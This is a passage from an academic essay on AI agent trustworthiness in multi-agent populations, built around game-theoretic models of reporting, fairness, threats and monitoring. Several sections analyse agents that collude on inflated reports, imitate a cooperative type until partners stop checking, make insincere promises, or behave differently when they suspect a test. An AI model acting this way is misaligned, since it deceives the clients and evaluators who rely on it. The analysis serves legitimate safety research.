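The position paper *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) goes further, claiming that the pattern of who interacts with whom determines whether a system is safe more than any property of the individual agents does. It reports that a system's output can vary dramatically when the same agents act in a different order. If that is common, the shares m(t) don't fully describe a population, because reordering the agents leaves them unchanged. V would then have to depend on the arrangement as well as the partner's strategy. The arrangement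 doesn't always matter, though. When Shen and colleagues varied which members of their consulting teams could email each other, the scores stayed much the same.

In some cases the conclusion holds even if the third premise is false. A self-driving car that keeps to the left whatever other cars do is safe in Britain but would soon cause a crash in France. It behaves the same way in both countries, but whether its passengers are safe depends on how other people drive. An unconditional agent can therefore be trustworthy in one population and not in another, and in this case the fault is that the car does not adapt.

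### Objections to a relative verdict

Many people will feel that an agent which is honest only because its neighbours are honest doesn't deserve to be called trustworthy. They seem to object to the strategic reporting agent because it uses its neighbours' conduct to decide whether to cheat, rather than because it depends on their conduct at all. A human driver keeps left in Britain because everyone else does, would keep right in France for the same reason, and is no worse a driver for it. The population account can't distinguish the strategic agent from a sincerely accurate one where half of the agents inflate, since it gives both a score of 1. That difference matters to a client who thinks the population might change.

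Populations often change after someone has issued a verdict. The change doesn't make the verdict false if it names the population it covers, but a client may go on relying on it in the new population. It therefore helps to know how close the agent is to changing its conduct. The strategic agent starts to inflate when more than two thirds of the others do. If half of them inflate now, that share has to rise by about 17 percentage points to pass the threshold, but if 65% do, a rise of less than 2 points is enough. The agent scores 1 in both cases, so the score should be reported with the distance to the threshold. A verdict can also stop holding over time even if no agent joins or leaves. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations whose agents deal with one another, warns that agents which each passed their own evaluation can still fail together, and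 that such failures often take time to emerge and spread.

A relative verdict is also hard to reconcile with one view of what makes an AI system the same system over time. Ferrario holds that two systems of a given kind are the same only if they perform the same function, meet the same criteria of trustworthiness and keep compatible levels of it. Ferrario doesn't discuss populations of agents, but if we combine this view with the population account, an agent whose score falls from 1 to 0 because its neighbours changed has become a different system, though nobody has altered it. We could then no longer say that the same agent behaves well in one group and badly in another, which is the observation the population account is meant to explain. One of the two views has to change, and it is easier to drop the score from the test of identity.

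The objection from copies is that an agent may meet mostly copies of itself, in which case m is no longer independent of s. Hammond and colleagues note that software is easy to duplicate and that developers can spread the cost of training a system over millions of instances. Suppose that copies of the strategic agent make up half of the population and that 80% of the other agents inflate. If the copies report accurately, the share of inflators is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Inflating is then worth 9 × 0.4 − 6 = −2.4, so each copy does best by being accurate. If the copies inflate, the share is 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9 and inflating is worth 9 × 0.9 − 6 = 2.1, so each copy does best by inflating. Whether the agent is trustworthy therefore depends on whether its copies are accurate, which the rest of the population doesn't determine.

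The equilibrium version of the population account can still be used here if the evaluator specifies the equilibrium. In the extreme case, where every agent is a copy of the same agent, the score no longer depends on anyone else's agents. A developer that supplies a whole market could then be held accountable for the population as well as the agent.

Usually no single developer is in that position, which makes it hard to assign blame. If an agent inflates a report because four in five of its neighbours do, its developer can point to the neighbours, and each neighbour's developer can do the same. Hammond and colleagues list diffuse accountability and liability among the unsolved problems of multi-agent systems. A relative verdict can help if someone writes it down in advance. Suppose a developer guarantees accurate reports wherever at most 60% of the other agents inflate. An operator who deploys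 the agent where 80% do has ignored the guarantee's limit, and a developer whose agent inflates where 50% do has broken the guarantee. Blame is harder to assign when the share of inflating agents rises from 50% to 80% through the separate decisions of a hundred companies, none of which could have foreseen the total. In such cases, the disposition account at least clearly blames whoever built an agent that was ready to cheat.

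### Whether the rule itself is the disposition

A defender of the disposition account can accept all three premises and still reject the conclusion. The strategic agent follows the same rule in every population, which is to report accurately until more than two thirds of the others inflate. Its neighbours only determine which part of the rule we see. Similarly, a ladder rated for 150 kilograms has the same rating whoever climbs it, but whether someone should climb it also depends on their weight. Whether to rely on an agent could likewise depend on both a fixed property of the agent and facts about its neighbours, and we could keep the word "trustworthiness" for the fixed property. The premises show that reliance should take the population into account, but not that the population has to be part of the definition.

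This reply has support in metaphysics, where many philosophers think that dispositions are intrinsic, meaning that a thing has them because of what it is like in itself, whatever is around it. In *Finkish Dispositions* (1997), David Lewis held that exact duplicates governed by the same laws of nature have the same dispositions. Two copies of an agent's software are exact duplicates in every respect that affects what they would do. If trustworthiness is a disposition and Lewis is right, a copy among mostly honest agents and a copy among mostly dishonest ones must be equally trustworthy.

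The philosopher Jennifer McKitrick argues that some dispositions are extrinsic, so a thing can lose them without changing in itself. One of her examples, from Sydney Shoemaker, is a key with the power to open a certain door. If someone changes the lock, the key loses that power, although the key itself is the same. Another is a city vulnerable to air attack. When its government builds a perfect defence system outside the city, the city stops being vulnerable, though nothing inside it has changed.

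Park (2017), in *Against Extrinsic Dispositions*, sets out and then criticises the marks McKitrick uses to identify dispositions. A disposition has a characteristic manifestation, circumstances that typically trigger it, a true statement about what the thing would do in those circumstances, and a plainly dispositional name. Trustworthiness as the population account defines it seems to have all of these. The manifestation is good conduct, the circumstances are that someone relies on the agent in this population, and it is true that the agent would act well if they did. If McKitrick is right, trustworthiness could be a genuine disposition that an agent has in some company and lacks in others, just as the key has its power only while the old lock is in the door.

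Her critics describe the key differently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, George Molnar answers that the key was only ever disposed to open locks of a certain type, and still is. The defender's reply makes the same point about agents, since the strategic agent is disposed to report accurately among mostly accurate agents and remains so wherever it goes. Park argues that the key keeps even its power to open that particular door, because it would open the door if someone put the old lock back. Park also objects that extrinsic dispositions explain nothing. The key's shape and solidity explain why the door opens, and a property that the key can lose without itself changing adds nothing to that explanation.

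Park's point about explanation seems right for agents. The agent's rule and the share of inflators together explain why it inflates, and calling it "untrustworthy here" adds no further explanation. But the label is still useful to someone deciding whether to rely on the agent, just as it helps to know whether a key will open a particular door. Park's test for keeping a disposition is also too permissive to be useful here. By that test, the strategic agent stays trustworthy among dishonest neighbours because it would be accurate if they became honest. A career fraudster would also count as trustworthy, because he would behave well under police supervision.

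Philosophers disagree about whether all dispositions are intrinsic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes McKitrick's examples as hard to dismiss and treats the thesis as false, while Park defends it. Even if dispositions are intrinsic, the other agents can still have a role. Lewis reports the philosopher C. B. Martin's observation that dispositions can come in pairs, where two things respond to each other's presence by doing something jointly. Two matching inflated reports are such a joint response, because neither agent can produce the match alone. Each agent would then have its own half of the tendency to collude, and an evaluator who examined one agent would find only that half.

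Even if the agent's rule is a fixed, intrinsic disposition, that isn't enough to defend the disposition account as most of its supporters understand it, because they want trustworthiness to depend on motive, and a rule is not a motive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some things are fragile because of their irregular atomic structure and others because of weak bonds between their molecules. Similarly, one agent could follow a rule because it fears being caught, and another could follow the same rule because its training rewarded it for matching whatever its neighbours did. The defender also has to specify the populations in which the rule must lead to good conduct. Few agents could behave well in every population, and a defender who names only the one where we are using the agent has adopted the population account.

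A rule can also be fixed even if no one can work out what it is. Franco and Gershenson prove that no algorithm can decide, for every agent able to run programs, whether it will ever run a given dangerous one. If memory and running time are limited, the question becomes decidable but remains intractable in general, even with a complete description of the agent. These results concern the hardest cases, and many particular agents may be easy to predict. But they do mean that someone can know an agent's code or weights without knowing its response curve.

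It remains disputed whether "trustworthy" should describe the whole rule an agent follows or the conduct that rule leads to in one population. The choice affects what a developer can usefully put on a label. A ladder's weight rating is useful because people know roughly what they weigh. Few buyers of an AI agent know what share of the agents it will meet are dishonest, so a label with only the rule would often leave them unable to decide whether to rely on it. With a label that read only "trustworthy in this market", they could decide today but wouldn't know when to stop relying on the agent.

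## Why one set of aims can produce different conduct

Buyers would learn even less from a label that gave only an agent's aims than from one that gave its rule, because agents with the same aims can follow different rules. The rule that serves an agent best depends on who else is present, what they do and what the agent believes about them.

### Types and strategies

Harsanyi separates an agent's type from its strategy. A player's type is fixed before the game begins, like a hand of cards. A strategy specifies an action for every type the player might have had, so it is a function from types to actions. For example, a firm might follow the strategy "charge 10 if my costs are low and 14 if they are high". Another firm with the same low costs might charge 12 because it expects its rival to charge a high price.

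An agent's best strategy depends partly on how common the other types are. It also depends on what agents of each type do. Knowing every agent's type may not settle this, because a type includes beliefs about the other agents' types but not about what they will do. Suppose every agent in the reporting example is strategic and they all know this. Each one still has to guess whether the others will inflate.

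### Two equilibria in the reporting example

In the reporting example, an agent gets 9q − 6 from inflating, where q is the share of the population that inflates, and 0 from being accurate. Universal accuracy is an equilibrium because an agent that inflated alone would lose 6. Universal inflation is also an equilibrium because each agent gains 3 and would get 0 by switching to accuracy.

There is also an unstable equilibrium at the threshold, where exactly 2/3 of the population inflates. If the share rises slightly, inflating becomes the better choice for everyone, and if it falls slightly, accuracy does. This instability matters most in populations whose make-up changes over time.

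The payoffs alone don't determine which equilibrium to expect. One agent might reason that all of them would earn 3 by inflating together and nothing by being accurate, conclude that the others will surely inflate, and inflate too. Another might have no idea what the others will do and treat the two reports as equally likely. That puts q at 0.5, below the threshold, so this agent reports accurately. Both agents have read the payoffs correctly, so two developers could build agents with identical aims and end up with one honest population and one dishonest one.

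### How honest agents affect the rest

Suppose that a share h of the population reports accurately whatever the others do. These could be agents with a strong enough dislike of misreporting, or agents whose software blocks inflated figures. Harsanyi treats an action that a player can't take as one with an extremely low payoff, so game theory can treat both kinds of agent alike. Under the disposition account, only the first kind would be trustworthy, since the second may have no objection to cheating.

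At most 1 − h of the population can now inflate, so inflating is worth at most

9(1 − h) − 6 = 3 − 9h.

This is negative when h is greater than 1/3, so every strategic agent that knows h reports accurately, whatever it expects the other strategic agents to do.

| Share of honest agents (h) | Largest possible share that inflates | Most that inflating can be worth | What the strategic agents do in equilibrium |
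|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 | All inflating and all accurate are both possible |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | All inflating and all accurate are both possible |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.6 | All report accurately |

The strategic agents have the same aims in every row. Only the number of agents with a fixed disposition to be honest changes, and once these make up more than 1/3 of all agents, they determine what all the others do. For this to happen, the honest share must exceed g/(g + l), where g is the gain from joint inflation and l is the loss from lone inflation. A client who raised the penalty for lone inflation from 6 to 12 would therefore need just over a fifth of the agents to be honest.

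Agents that always inflate have the opposite effect, but it takes more of them. They make inflation the best response for every strategic agent only when they exceed 2/3 of the population, because an agent loses more by inflating alone than it gains by inflating with a partner.

This result is a problem for both definitions of trustworthiness. At h = 0.4, only the honest 40% are trustworthy under the disposition account, although the client gets accurate figures from every agent. Under the population account, every agent scores 1, so the scores don't show that the others report accurately because of the honest agents. An operator who looked only at the scores might replace a quarter of the honest agents with cheaper strategic ones. That would reduce h to 0.3 and make widespread inflation possible again, even though each new agent had the same score as the one it replaced. An operator therefore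 needs to know something about the agents' dispositions to use the population account safely.

The strategic agents also have to be able to see how many agents are honest. Suppose h is 0.4 but the strategic agents think it is 0.2. They may expect q to be 0.8 and all inflate. But q is then only 0.6, so each of them loses 0.6 on average, and the client gets false figures until the strategic agents discover their mistake.

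Sudden changes like this occur in other models too. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) describes a model by Moon and Conitzer in which players on a social network can hear about each other's defections. As the researchers gradually changed the model's parameters, the group able to sustain cooperation shrank abruptly from every player to none.

### Agents with almost the right aims

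The reporting agent cares only about its own payoff, but its aims alone may not explain its conduct. Conitzer and Oesterheld give an example in which the agents want almost exactly what people want. Two agents each supply one part of a service and choose a quality from 0 to 7. The service is only as good as its weaker part, and people want it to be as good as possible. Each agent's payoff is the quality of the service plus a bonus, which is 4 for the agent that chose the lower quality, or 2 each if they chose the same.

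If both agents choose 7, each gets 7 + 2 = 9. An agent that drops to 6 gets 6 + 4 = 10, and its partner then does better by dropping to 5. Each agent can gain by undercutting the other by one until both choose 0 and get 2 each, which is the only equilibrium. A longer quality scale can make the bonus as small as we like relative to what the agents could gain, but they still end up at 0.

If one of these agents is paired with a partner that always chooses 7, its best response is 6, so people get a service of quality 6 instead of 0. The same small flaw in the agent's aims lowers quality by one point with this partner and by seven points with another agent like itself. An evaluator who judged the flaw by its size would miss this difference.

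An agent's aims and the other agents around it may still not determine what it does. Conitzer and Oesterheld also consider a Prisoner's Dilemma between an agent and a near-copy of itself. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and its partner 0. Suppose the agent believes they will make the same choice with probability p. Under evidential decision theory, it treats its own choice as evidence of the copy's, so cooperating is worth 3p and defecting is worth p + 4(1 − p) = 4 − 3p. It therefore cooperates when p is above 2/3. Under causal decision theory, it counts only what its choice causes. Its choice doesn't cause the copy's, so it defects at every value of p. Two agents with the same payoffs and beliefs could therefore act in opposite ways because they follow different decision theories, and philosophers still disagree about which theory is right.

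### Two ideas of fairness

In Clifton (2020), *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment*, two agents clash even though their developers trained both to be fair. The agents play Chicken, a game that resembles two drivers meeting at a narrow bridge. Each can yield or insist on going first, and if both insist they crash, which is worse for each than yielding. Clifton's version is asymmetric. The average payoffs in the post imply that, when only one agent yields, the first agent gets 5 for going first and −1.5 for yielding, while the second gets only 2 for going first and −1 for yielding.

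The agents play this game over and over without end. Results known as folk theorems show that such a game has a vast number of equilibria. Any division of the benefits can be one, as long as it gives each player at least what that player could secure alone, because each can threaten a long punishment for departures from the plan. Two of these plans look fair:

- The agents take turns to go first. The first agent then averages (5 − 1.5)/2 = 1.75 and the second averages (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5.
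- The agents equalise their payoffs. The second agent goes first 12 times for every 7 times that the first agent does, and both average 17/19, or about 0.9.

Suppose one company trains an agent to take turns, and another trains a second agent to equalise payoffs. Over 38 crossings, the first agent expects to go first 19 times and the second expects to go first 24 times. Those expectations add up to 43, so the agents crash at least five times. Each sees the other break what it regards as the fair plan and punishes it by insisting on going first, which causes more crashes. Neither agent would have had any trouble with a partner from its own company.

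This case is harder for the disposition account to explain than the reporting example. In that example, a defender of the account could say that the strategic agent had been ready to cheat all along. But in this case both agents want a fair outcome and are willing to accept less than they could demand. The defender might reply that a truly fair agent would notice its partner's different idea of fairness and adjust.

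In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021), Stastny, Lyzhov, Clifton and colleagues tested both the clash and this remedy on trained agents. In their simplest game, two agents get 4 and 1 if both choose the first option, 2 each if both choose the second, and nothing if their choices differ. The first option gives the higher total, but the second is better for whoever gets less. The researchers trained some agents to favour the total and others to avoid inequality, then paired agents that had not trained together.

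In games with only one cooperative outcome, such as the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, agents that had not trained together usually cooperated. In the bargaining games, they did somewhat worse than agents that had trained together, even when both partners had the same standard of fairness, and much worse when their standards differed. In one game, agents punished partners for moves that followed a different but impartial standard. The experiment shows that such clashes occur in practice as well as in theory, but it can't show how often they would occur between commercial agents, because the agents tested were simple programs with full knowledge of each other's rewards.

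The researchers also built agents that could use several standards and would switch when a partner seemed to follow a different one. In the simplest game, the two agents then failed to coordinate only when they had no standard in common. But a flexible agent ends up following the standard of any partner that never switches, so a company could gain by deploying an inflexible agent among flexible ones. Flexibility also makes an agent's conduct depend more on its partner, so if a fair disposition requires it, we should expect a fair agent to behave differently with different partners.

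### A threat that neither side wanted carried out

Agents can also clash because they have different beliefs. In Clifton's second case, a threatener demands resources from a target and threatens to do something terrible if the target refuses. Some threateners can commit to carrying out a threat, while others can only bluff. Carrying out the threat is the worst outcome for both agents.

Suppose the target loses G if it gives in, and a larger amount, L, if it refuses and the threatener carries out the threat. Suppose also that bluffers make threats as readily as committed agents do, so a threat isn't evidence either way. If the target thinks the threatener is committed with probability p, its average loss from refusing is pL. It gives in when pL is greater than G, or when p is above G/L.

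A threatener that can commit itself will do so only if it expects the target to give in. It can't observe p, so it has to rely on an estimate, p′, of what the target believes. It makes the threat when p′ is above G/L. The target refuses, and the threatener carries out the threat, when

p < G/L < p′.

If the target loses 10 by giving in (G) and 50 if the threat is carried out (L), G/L is 0.2, so the target refuses when it thinks the probability of commitment is below 20%. A target that puts the probability at 10% refuses, because it expects to lose only 5 by doing so. If the threatener thinks the target's estimate is 30%, it expects the target to give in and lose 10 rather than risk an average loss of 15, so it commits itself, and the target loses 50. If the threatener had thought the estimate was 15%, it would have made no threat, although its aims would have been the same.

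If both agents use the same probability and know that they do, the condition can't hold, because one number can't be both above and below G/L. So no one carries out a threat. But the target can still be extorted, since at a shared probability of 30% it pays the 10.

Experience won't necessarily correct the mistaken belief. Clifton's *Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings* discusses cases where several models of an agent fit the evidence equally well. If everyone has always given in to a threatener, its record looks the same whether or not it was bluffing. Clifton suggests that developers could agree in advance on how their agents will use data both sides have seen to estimate the probability that a threatener is committed to its threat. Averaging the agents' own estimates might not work, because the target has an incentive to understate its estimate.

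### Imitating a cooperative agent

Uncertainty about types can also make agents behave better. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) studies two players over a fixed number of rounds. Each gets 1 per round if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets *a* > 1 and the other gets *b* < 0.

In the last round, defecting is better whatever the other player does. In the round before, neither player can affect what happens in the last round, so both defect then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Two strategic players who know all this will therefore defect in every round. But people in experiments often cooperate for at least part of the game.

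Kreps and colleagues explain this by supposing that the second player assigns a small probability δ to the first player following tit-for-tat, a rule that begins by cooperating and then copies whatever the other player did in the previous round. The first player is in fact strategic. If it defects when tit-for-tat would cooperate, the second player learns this and both defect until the end, so the first player gains at most a from defecting.

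If it cooperates instead, it gets at least b in this round and its partner remains unsure. The partner could earn 1 in every round if it really faced tit-for-tat, so it has a lot to gain from continued cooperation even when δ is small. A player that copies its partner's moves never falls far behind the partner's total, so the first player benefits too. With n rounds left, including the current one, Kreps and colleagues show that the rounds after this one are worth at least δ(n − 2) + 3b − a to the first player. Cooperating is therefore certainly better when

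b + δ(n − 2) + 3b − a > a,

which means when n is greater than (2a − 4b + 2δ)/δ.

If a is 1.5, b is −1 and δ is 10%, this comes to 72 rounds. In a game of 1,000 rounds, the strategic player therefore acts exactly like a tit-for-tat player for at least the first 928. Kreps and colleagues note that their limits are loose, so the imitation may last longer.

Throughout that time the partner learns nothing about which kind of player it faces. Its probability starts at 10% and is still 10% after 928 rounds of good conduct, because both kinds of player would have produced the same record. An auditor couldn't tell them apart from that record either. On the disposition account the two players may differ greatly, but the evidence that would distinguish them doesn't yet exist.

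The strategic player has reason to imitate a rule only if the rule discourages its partner from defecting. Tit-for-tat does this because, although it is fixed, it punishes a partner that defects. A player that always cooperated would not be worth imitating here, because a strategic partner would defect against it every time. In the reporting example, unconditional honesty is enough to discourage cheating, because an accurate report exposes a partner's inflated one.

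The result is the same whether the tit-for-tat player can only follow that rule or has payoffs that make it prefer to. Such a player doesn't even have to exist. Kreps and colleagues describe a case in which the second player knows that the first is strategic, but the first isn't sure that the second knows. The first still pretends to be a tit-for-tat player, and the second pretends to believe it, because both do better that way.

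Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the reputation model directly on human players and found that it seemed to predict well. But other causes can produce similar conduct. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that even without a tit-for-tat player, players can cooperate in equilibrium if there is a slight departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds. A good record might therefore come from a real commitment to tit-for-tat, from imitation of it, or from doubt about when the game ends. An observer could learn more from a round the agent believes is the last, but such a round is hard to stage if the agent suspects a test.

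### Whether language models maximise anything

Game-theoretic models like these mostly describe strategic agents. Language models first learn to predict text, and further training then adjusts their answers. No one can extract a table of payoffs from the trained model, and it may change its answer when someone rewords the question. A critic could reasonably doubt that theorems about utility maximisers apply to language models.

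Several of the conclusions require only that agents appear to act strategically. The reporting example has two equilibria as long as agents inflate when many others do and don't inflate when few do. An agent that copied the majority would behave this way without wanting anything. Its threshold would be 1/2 instead of 2/3, so more than half of the population would have to be honest to rule out inflation. In general, if agents inflate only when the share of inflators is above some threshold, the honest share has to exceed 1 minus that threshold. An evaluator can estimate the threshold by observing the agents in different populations.

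An agent's expectations can also be defined by its conduct alone. Harsanyi defines a player's subjective probabilities by the player's choices. In that sense, an agent expects four in five of the others to inflate if it chooses as someone with that expectation would.

Agents can also reach a bad equilibrium without reasoning about it. Conitzer and Oesterheld say that typical learning algorithms, which adjust an agent's choices according to its own rewards, would drive the quality of the shared service to zero. In Clifton's clash over fairness, even two agents that rigidly followed different schedules learned in training would crash in the same five rounds.

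The reassuring results depend on how agents respond to incentives. When 40% of a population is honest, the other agents stay accurate only if they respond to the prospect of a loss. An agent that exaggerates out of habit will keep doing so even though it loses money. Likewise, a shared estimate of the probability of commitment prevents anyone from carrying out a threat only if both sides correctly weigh what they stand to lose. The fact that an agent sometimes acts strategically is not enough reason to rely on either safeguard.

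An agent's aims predict its conduct in unfamiliar conditions only if the agent actually optimises for them, or comes close to doing so. Suppose the client raises the penalty for lone inflation from 6 to 12. A strategic agent that understands the change immediately raises its threshold from 2/3 to 12/15, or 0.8. An agent that has only learned to inflate above 2/3 might keep to that figure until it is retrained. Similarly, training on short games might teach an agent to cooperate early and defect near the end, but not to protect its reputation in front of a new kind of observer. A developer could get some evidence of which kind of agent it has by changing the penalty, telling the agent, and checking whether its threshold moves without further training.

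## When the mix of agents itself changes

In the examples so far, the share of honest agents in a population was fixed. Over months or years it can change, because users drop agents that cost them money, developers copy designs that sell, and operators imitate whatever seems to work for others. Evolutionary game theory models this process by giving each strategy a **fitness**, usually its average payoff in the current population. It assumes that strategies with above-average fitness become more common, whether or not anyone reasons about the game.

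In the reporting example, inflating does better than reporting accurately only when more than two thirds of the population inflates. Suppose each agent either always reports accurately or always inflates, and operators copy whichever type does better. If 70% of agents inflate at the start, operators will switch to inflating agents until all agents inflate. If 60% inflate, operators will switch to accurate agents until none inflate. The starting mix can therefore determine whether the population becomes entirely honest or entirely dishonest, even though no individual agent changes its disposition.

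The result also depends on who selects the agents. These payoffs go to the agents' operators, but a client who could tell which agents had inflated would drop them however common they were, and the share of honest agents would rise.

### Gauthier's constrained maximisers

The philosopher David Gauthier used a similar calculation to argue that self-interested people have reason to be moral. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he compares two dispositions in a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once. A **straightforward maximiser** does what is best for itself given what the other player does, so it always defects. A **constrained maximiser** cooperates with those it expects to cooperate, even though it would gain by defecting, and defects against everyone else.

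Let a player get 1 for defecting against a cooperator, 2/3 if both cooperate, 1/3 if both defect, and 0 for cooperating with a defector. Gauthier assumes that people are "translucent", which means others can judge their disposition better than by guessing but still make mistakes. His letters are as follows (his q has nothing to do with the share of inflating agents):

- p is the probability that two constrained maximisers who meet recognise each other and cooperate.
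- q is the probability that a constrained maximiser who meets a straightforward one fails to see it and gets exploited.
- r is the share of constrained maximisers in the population.

Everyone gets at least 1/3 except when exploited. A constrained maximiser gains another 1/3 by cooperating with its own kind, which happens with probability rp, and loses 1/3 when exploited, which happens with probability (1 − r)q. It therefore expects

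1/3 + rp/3 − (1 − r)q/3.

A straightforward maximiser gains an extra 2/3 whenever it exploits someone, so it expects

1/3 + 2rq/3.

The constrained maximiser does better when rp − (1 − r)q is greater than 2rq, which simplifies to

p/q > (r + 1)/r.

If half the population is constrained (r = 1/2), mutual recognition has to be more than 3 times as likely as exploitation. If only a tenth is, it has to be more than 11 times as likely, because there are few partners to cooperate with and many who would cheat. If p = 0.8 and q = 0.2, so that p/q is 4, constrained maximisers do better only when they make up more than a third of the population. Gauthier was asking which disposition a person should choose, but if people copy whoever does best, one third is a tipping point above which constraint spreads and below which it declines.

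A constrained maximiser poses a problem for both definitions of trustworthiness. It will give up a gain to keep faith with a cooperative partner, which is the sort of motive that counts as trustworthy on the disposition account. But it mostly defects among straightforward maximisers, so it scores badly in that setting on the population account.

The most obvious objection to Gauthier is that it would be better still to look like a constrained maximiser and defect. Successful fakers raise q, and the condition then fails, so Gauthier's conclusion depends on how hard faking is. People who deal with each other for years may be hard to fool, but a language model can easily make a promise whether or not it will keep it.

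Derek Parfit objected that even if it is rational to acquire a disposition, it needn't be rational to act on it. If a pill that made someone temporarily mad would save them from a robber, they would have good reason to take it, but what they did while mad would still be irrational. For someone deciding whether to rely on an agent, the objection matters only if the agent can reconsider. An agent that can't reconsider will cooperate whether or not cooperating is rational, but one that works out its best move afresh when it acts will defect, however good its reasons were for becoming a constrained maximiser.

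Peter Danielson, in *Artificial Morality* (1992), pointed out that Gauthier had compared too few dispositions. A constrained maximiser cooperates with an unconditional cooperator and gets 2/3. Danielson's "reciprocal cooperator" cooperates only when that is necessary to secure the other's cooperation, so it defects against the same partner and gets 1. It would therefore do better than constrained maximisers in a population with many unconditional cooperators. Gauthier's definition also leaves open what two constrained maximisers do when they meet. If each cooperates only when it expects the other to, they may both cooperate or both defect.

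### Why some dishonesty survives

Gauthier treats the probability of being fooled as fixed. The economist Robert Frank, in *Passions Within Reason* (1988), makes it depend on how carefully people look. Honest people show signs of honesty that are hard to fake, such as blushing when they lie, but reading these signs takes effort.

Suppose two honest partners each get a payoff of 4 and two dishonest partners each get 2. In a mixed pair, the dishonest partner gets 6 and the honest one gets 0. An honest person can give up 1 to check potential partners, which reliably finds an honest one and leaves a net payoff of 3. An honest person who takes the first partner who comes along gets 4h on average, where h is the honest share of the population.

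When 90% are honest, an honest person can expect 3.6 from an unchecked partner, so nobody checks. The dishonest then earn 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 2 = 5.6 and multiply. When only half are honest, an unchecked partner is worth 2, so honest people check and find each other. The dishonest can then deal only with each other, earning 2 each, and their share shrinks. The population therefore hovers around the point where 4h = 3, with about three quarters honest. If checking reduced the payoff by 0.4 instead of 1, the honest share would settle around 90%.

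In the reporting example, one kind of agent eventually takes over. Frank's result differs because checking protects honest people, and the more of them there are, the less reason anyone has to check.

### Models in which trust means checking less

Frank's honest people check a stranger once, whereas the partners in *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025) meet over many rounds and lose some payoff each time they check what the other did. The paper defines trust as reduced monitoring, much as *Trust Between AI Agents* does. Its model has five strategies and shows what happens to trustworthy and untrustworthy agents as the amount of checking changes.

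| Strategy | What it does |
|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Never checks |
| Always defect | Never checks |
| Tit-for-tat | Checks every round and copies the partner's last move |
| Trust-based cooperation | Starts as tit-for-tat, then cooperates and checks only occasionally once the partner has cooperated enough; goes back to tit-for-tat for good if it catches a defection |
| Trust-based defection | Cooperates until the partner is likely to have relaxed, then always defects |

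Suppose agents get 1 point a round for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, 1.5 for defecting alone and −0.5 for being exploited, and lose 0.25 each time they check on a partner. Partners play 50 rounds, and trust-based cooperators check a quarter of the time after the first three. In a cooperative population, tit-for-tat averages 0.75 points a round because it checks every time. Trust-based cooperators check in only about 15 rounds and average about 0.93, so they can displace tit-for-tat. Agents that always cooperate without checking get the full 1 point and can displace the trust-based cooperators. But defectors can then displace them, because defectors get 1.5 points a round against partners that never check.

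Trust-based defection does much worse against agents that still check sometimes. A trust-based cooperator catches the defector after about four rounds of defection, so the defector earns an average of only about 0.17 per round over the whole game. Once defectors have taken over, however, checking only lowers the payoff of a lone trust-based cooperator. Cooperation recovers if trust-based cooperators by chance come to make up somewhat more than a fifth of the population.

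Perret and colleagues simulated populations of 100 in which agents tend to copy those with higher payoffs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, trust-based cooperation was the most common strategy when checking reduced payoffs moderately, and constant defection was the most common when it reduced them a lot. Adding the two trust-based strategies increased cooperation at every level of reduction they tried. In stag hunts, adding them made little difference, because agents that always cooperate do well there without checking. That changed when agents sometimes made mistakes. One accidental defection can end cooperation between two tit-for-tat players, whereas a trust-based cooperator often fails to notice it, so a little inattention helps. Some of these results depend on agents being unable to adjust how often they check or to regain lost trust.

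In Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026), *Trust or Check?*, only one side does the checking. Developers sell either safe or unsafe AI systems. Users may always adopt a system, never adopt one, or play tit-for-tat by checking every round and adopting only after safe behaviour. Two further strategies check less often, one after a run of safe rounds and the other after a run of unsafe ones. With one set of values from the paper, over ten rounds, the developer's average payoff per round is:

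| Users' strategy | Safe developer | Unsafe developer |
|---|---|---|
| Always adopt | 3.5 | 3.9 |
| Tit-for-tat | 3.5 | 0.39 |
| Never adopt | −0.5 | 0 |

Safety costs the developer 0.5, while the penalty for unsafe systems is only 0.1. An unsafe developer therefore does better with users who never check, but loses most of its sales among users who do. If every user either always adopts or plays tit-for-tat, safety is more profitable as long as more than about 11% play tit-for-tat. These users protect everyone else, but only they bear the cost of checking. With safe developers, users who always adopt get 4 a round and those who check get 4 minus the cost, so checking tends to die out. Developers then turn unsafe, users lose 0.8 a round, and they stop adopting. A developer who then returned to safety would bear its cost without making a sale.

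Bashir and colleagues show that a market in which users always adopt safe systems is stable only if the penalty exceeds the cost of safety. If unsafe systems harm users, a market with no users and only unsafe developers is stable whatever the penalty. A large enough penalty can therefore keep a market safe but may not restore one that users have abandoned. If unsafe systems leave users better off than having none, and the penalty is too small, a market in which everyone adopts unsafe systems is also stable.

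In their simulations with the weak penalty, developers became safe when the cost of checking was low. At a cost of 0.5, safety rose and fell in cycles, and at a cost of 1, users stopped checking, developers became unsafe and adoption collapsed. The safe result at low cost may not last, because users who never check earn slightly more and should slowly become more common. When Bashir and colleagues replaced imitation with agents that learn by trial and error, safety persisted at higher costs, partly because the agents' random experiments kept some users checking. All these models let agents meet at random, and the one with developers represents regulators only as a fixed penalty.

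### A moral AI that reduces demand for itself

Agents with fixed dispositions can also change the people around them. *Discriminatory or Samaritan* (Booker, Miranda and colleagues, 2023) models people who play a Prisoner's Dilemma alongside AI agents and copy each other's strategies. When people gave little weight to payoffs in deciding whom to copy, AI agents that helped everyone increased human cooperation more than agents that helped only cooperators. Agents that helped everyone set an example of cooperation, but they also gave human defectors the highest payoff, so agents that helped only cooperators increased cooperation more when people mainly copied high earners.

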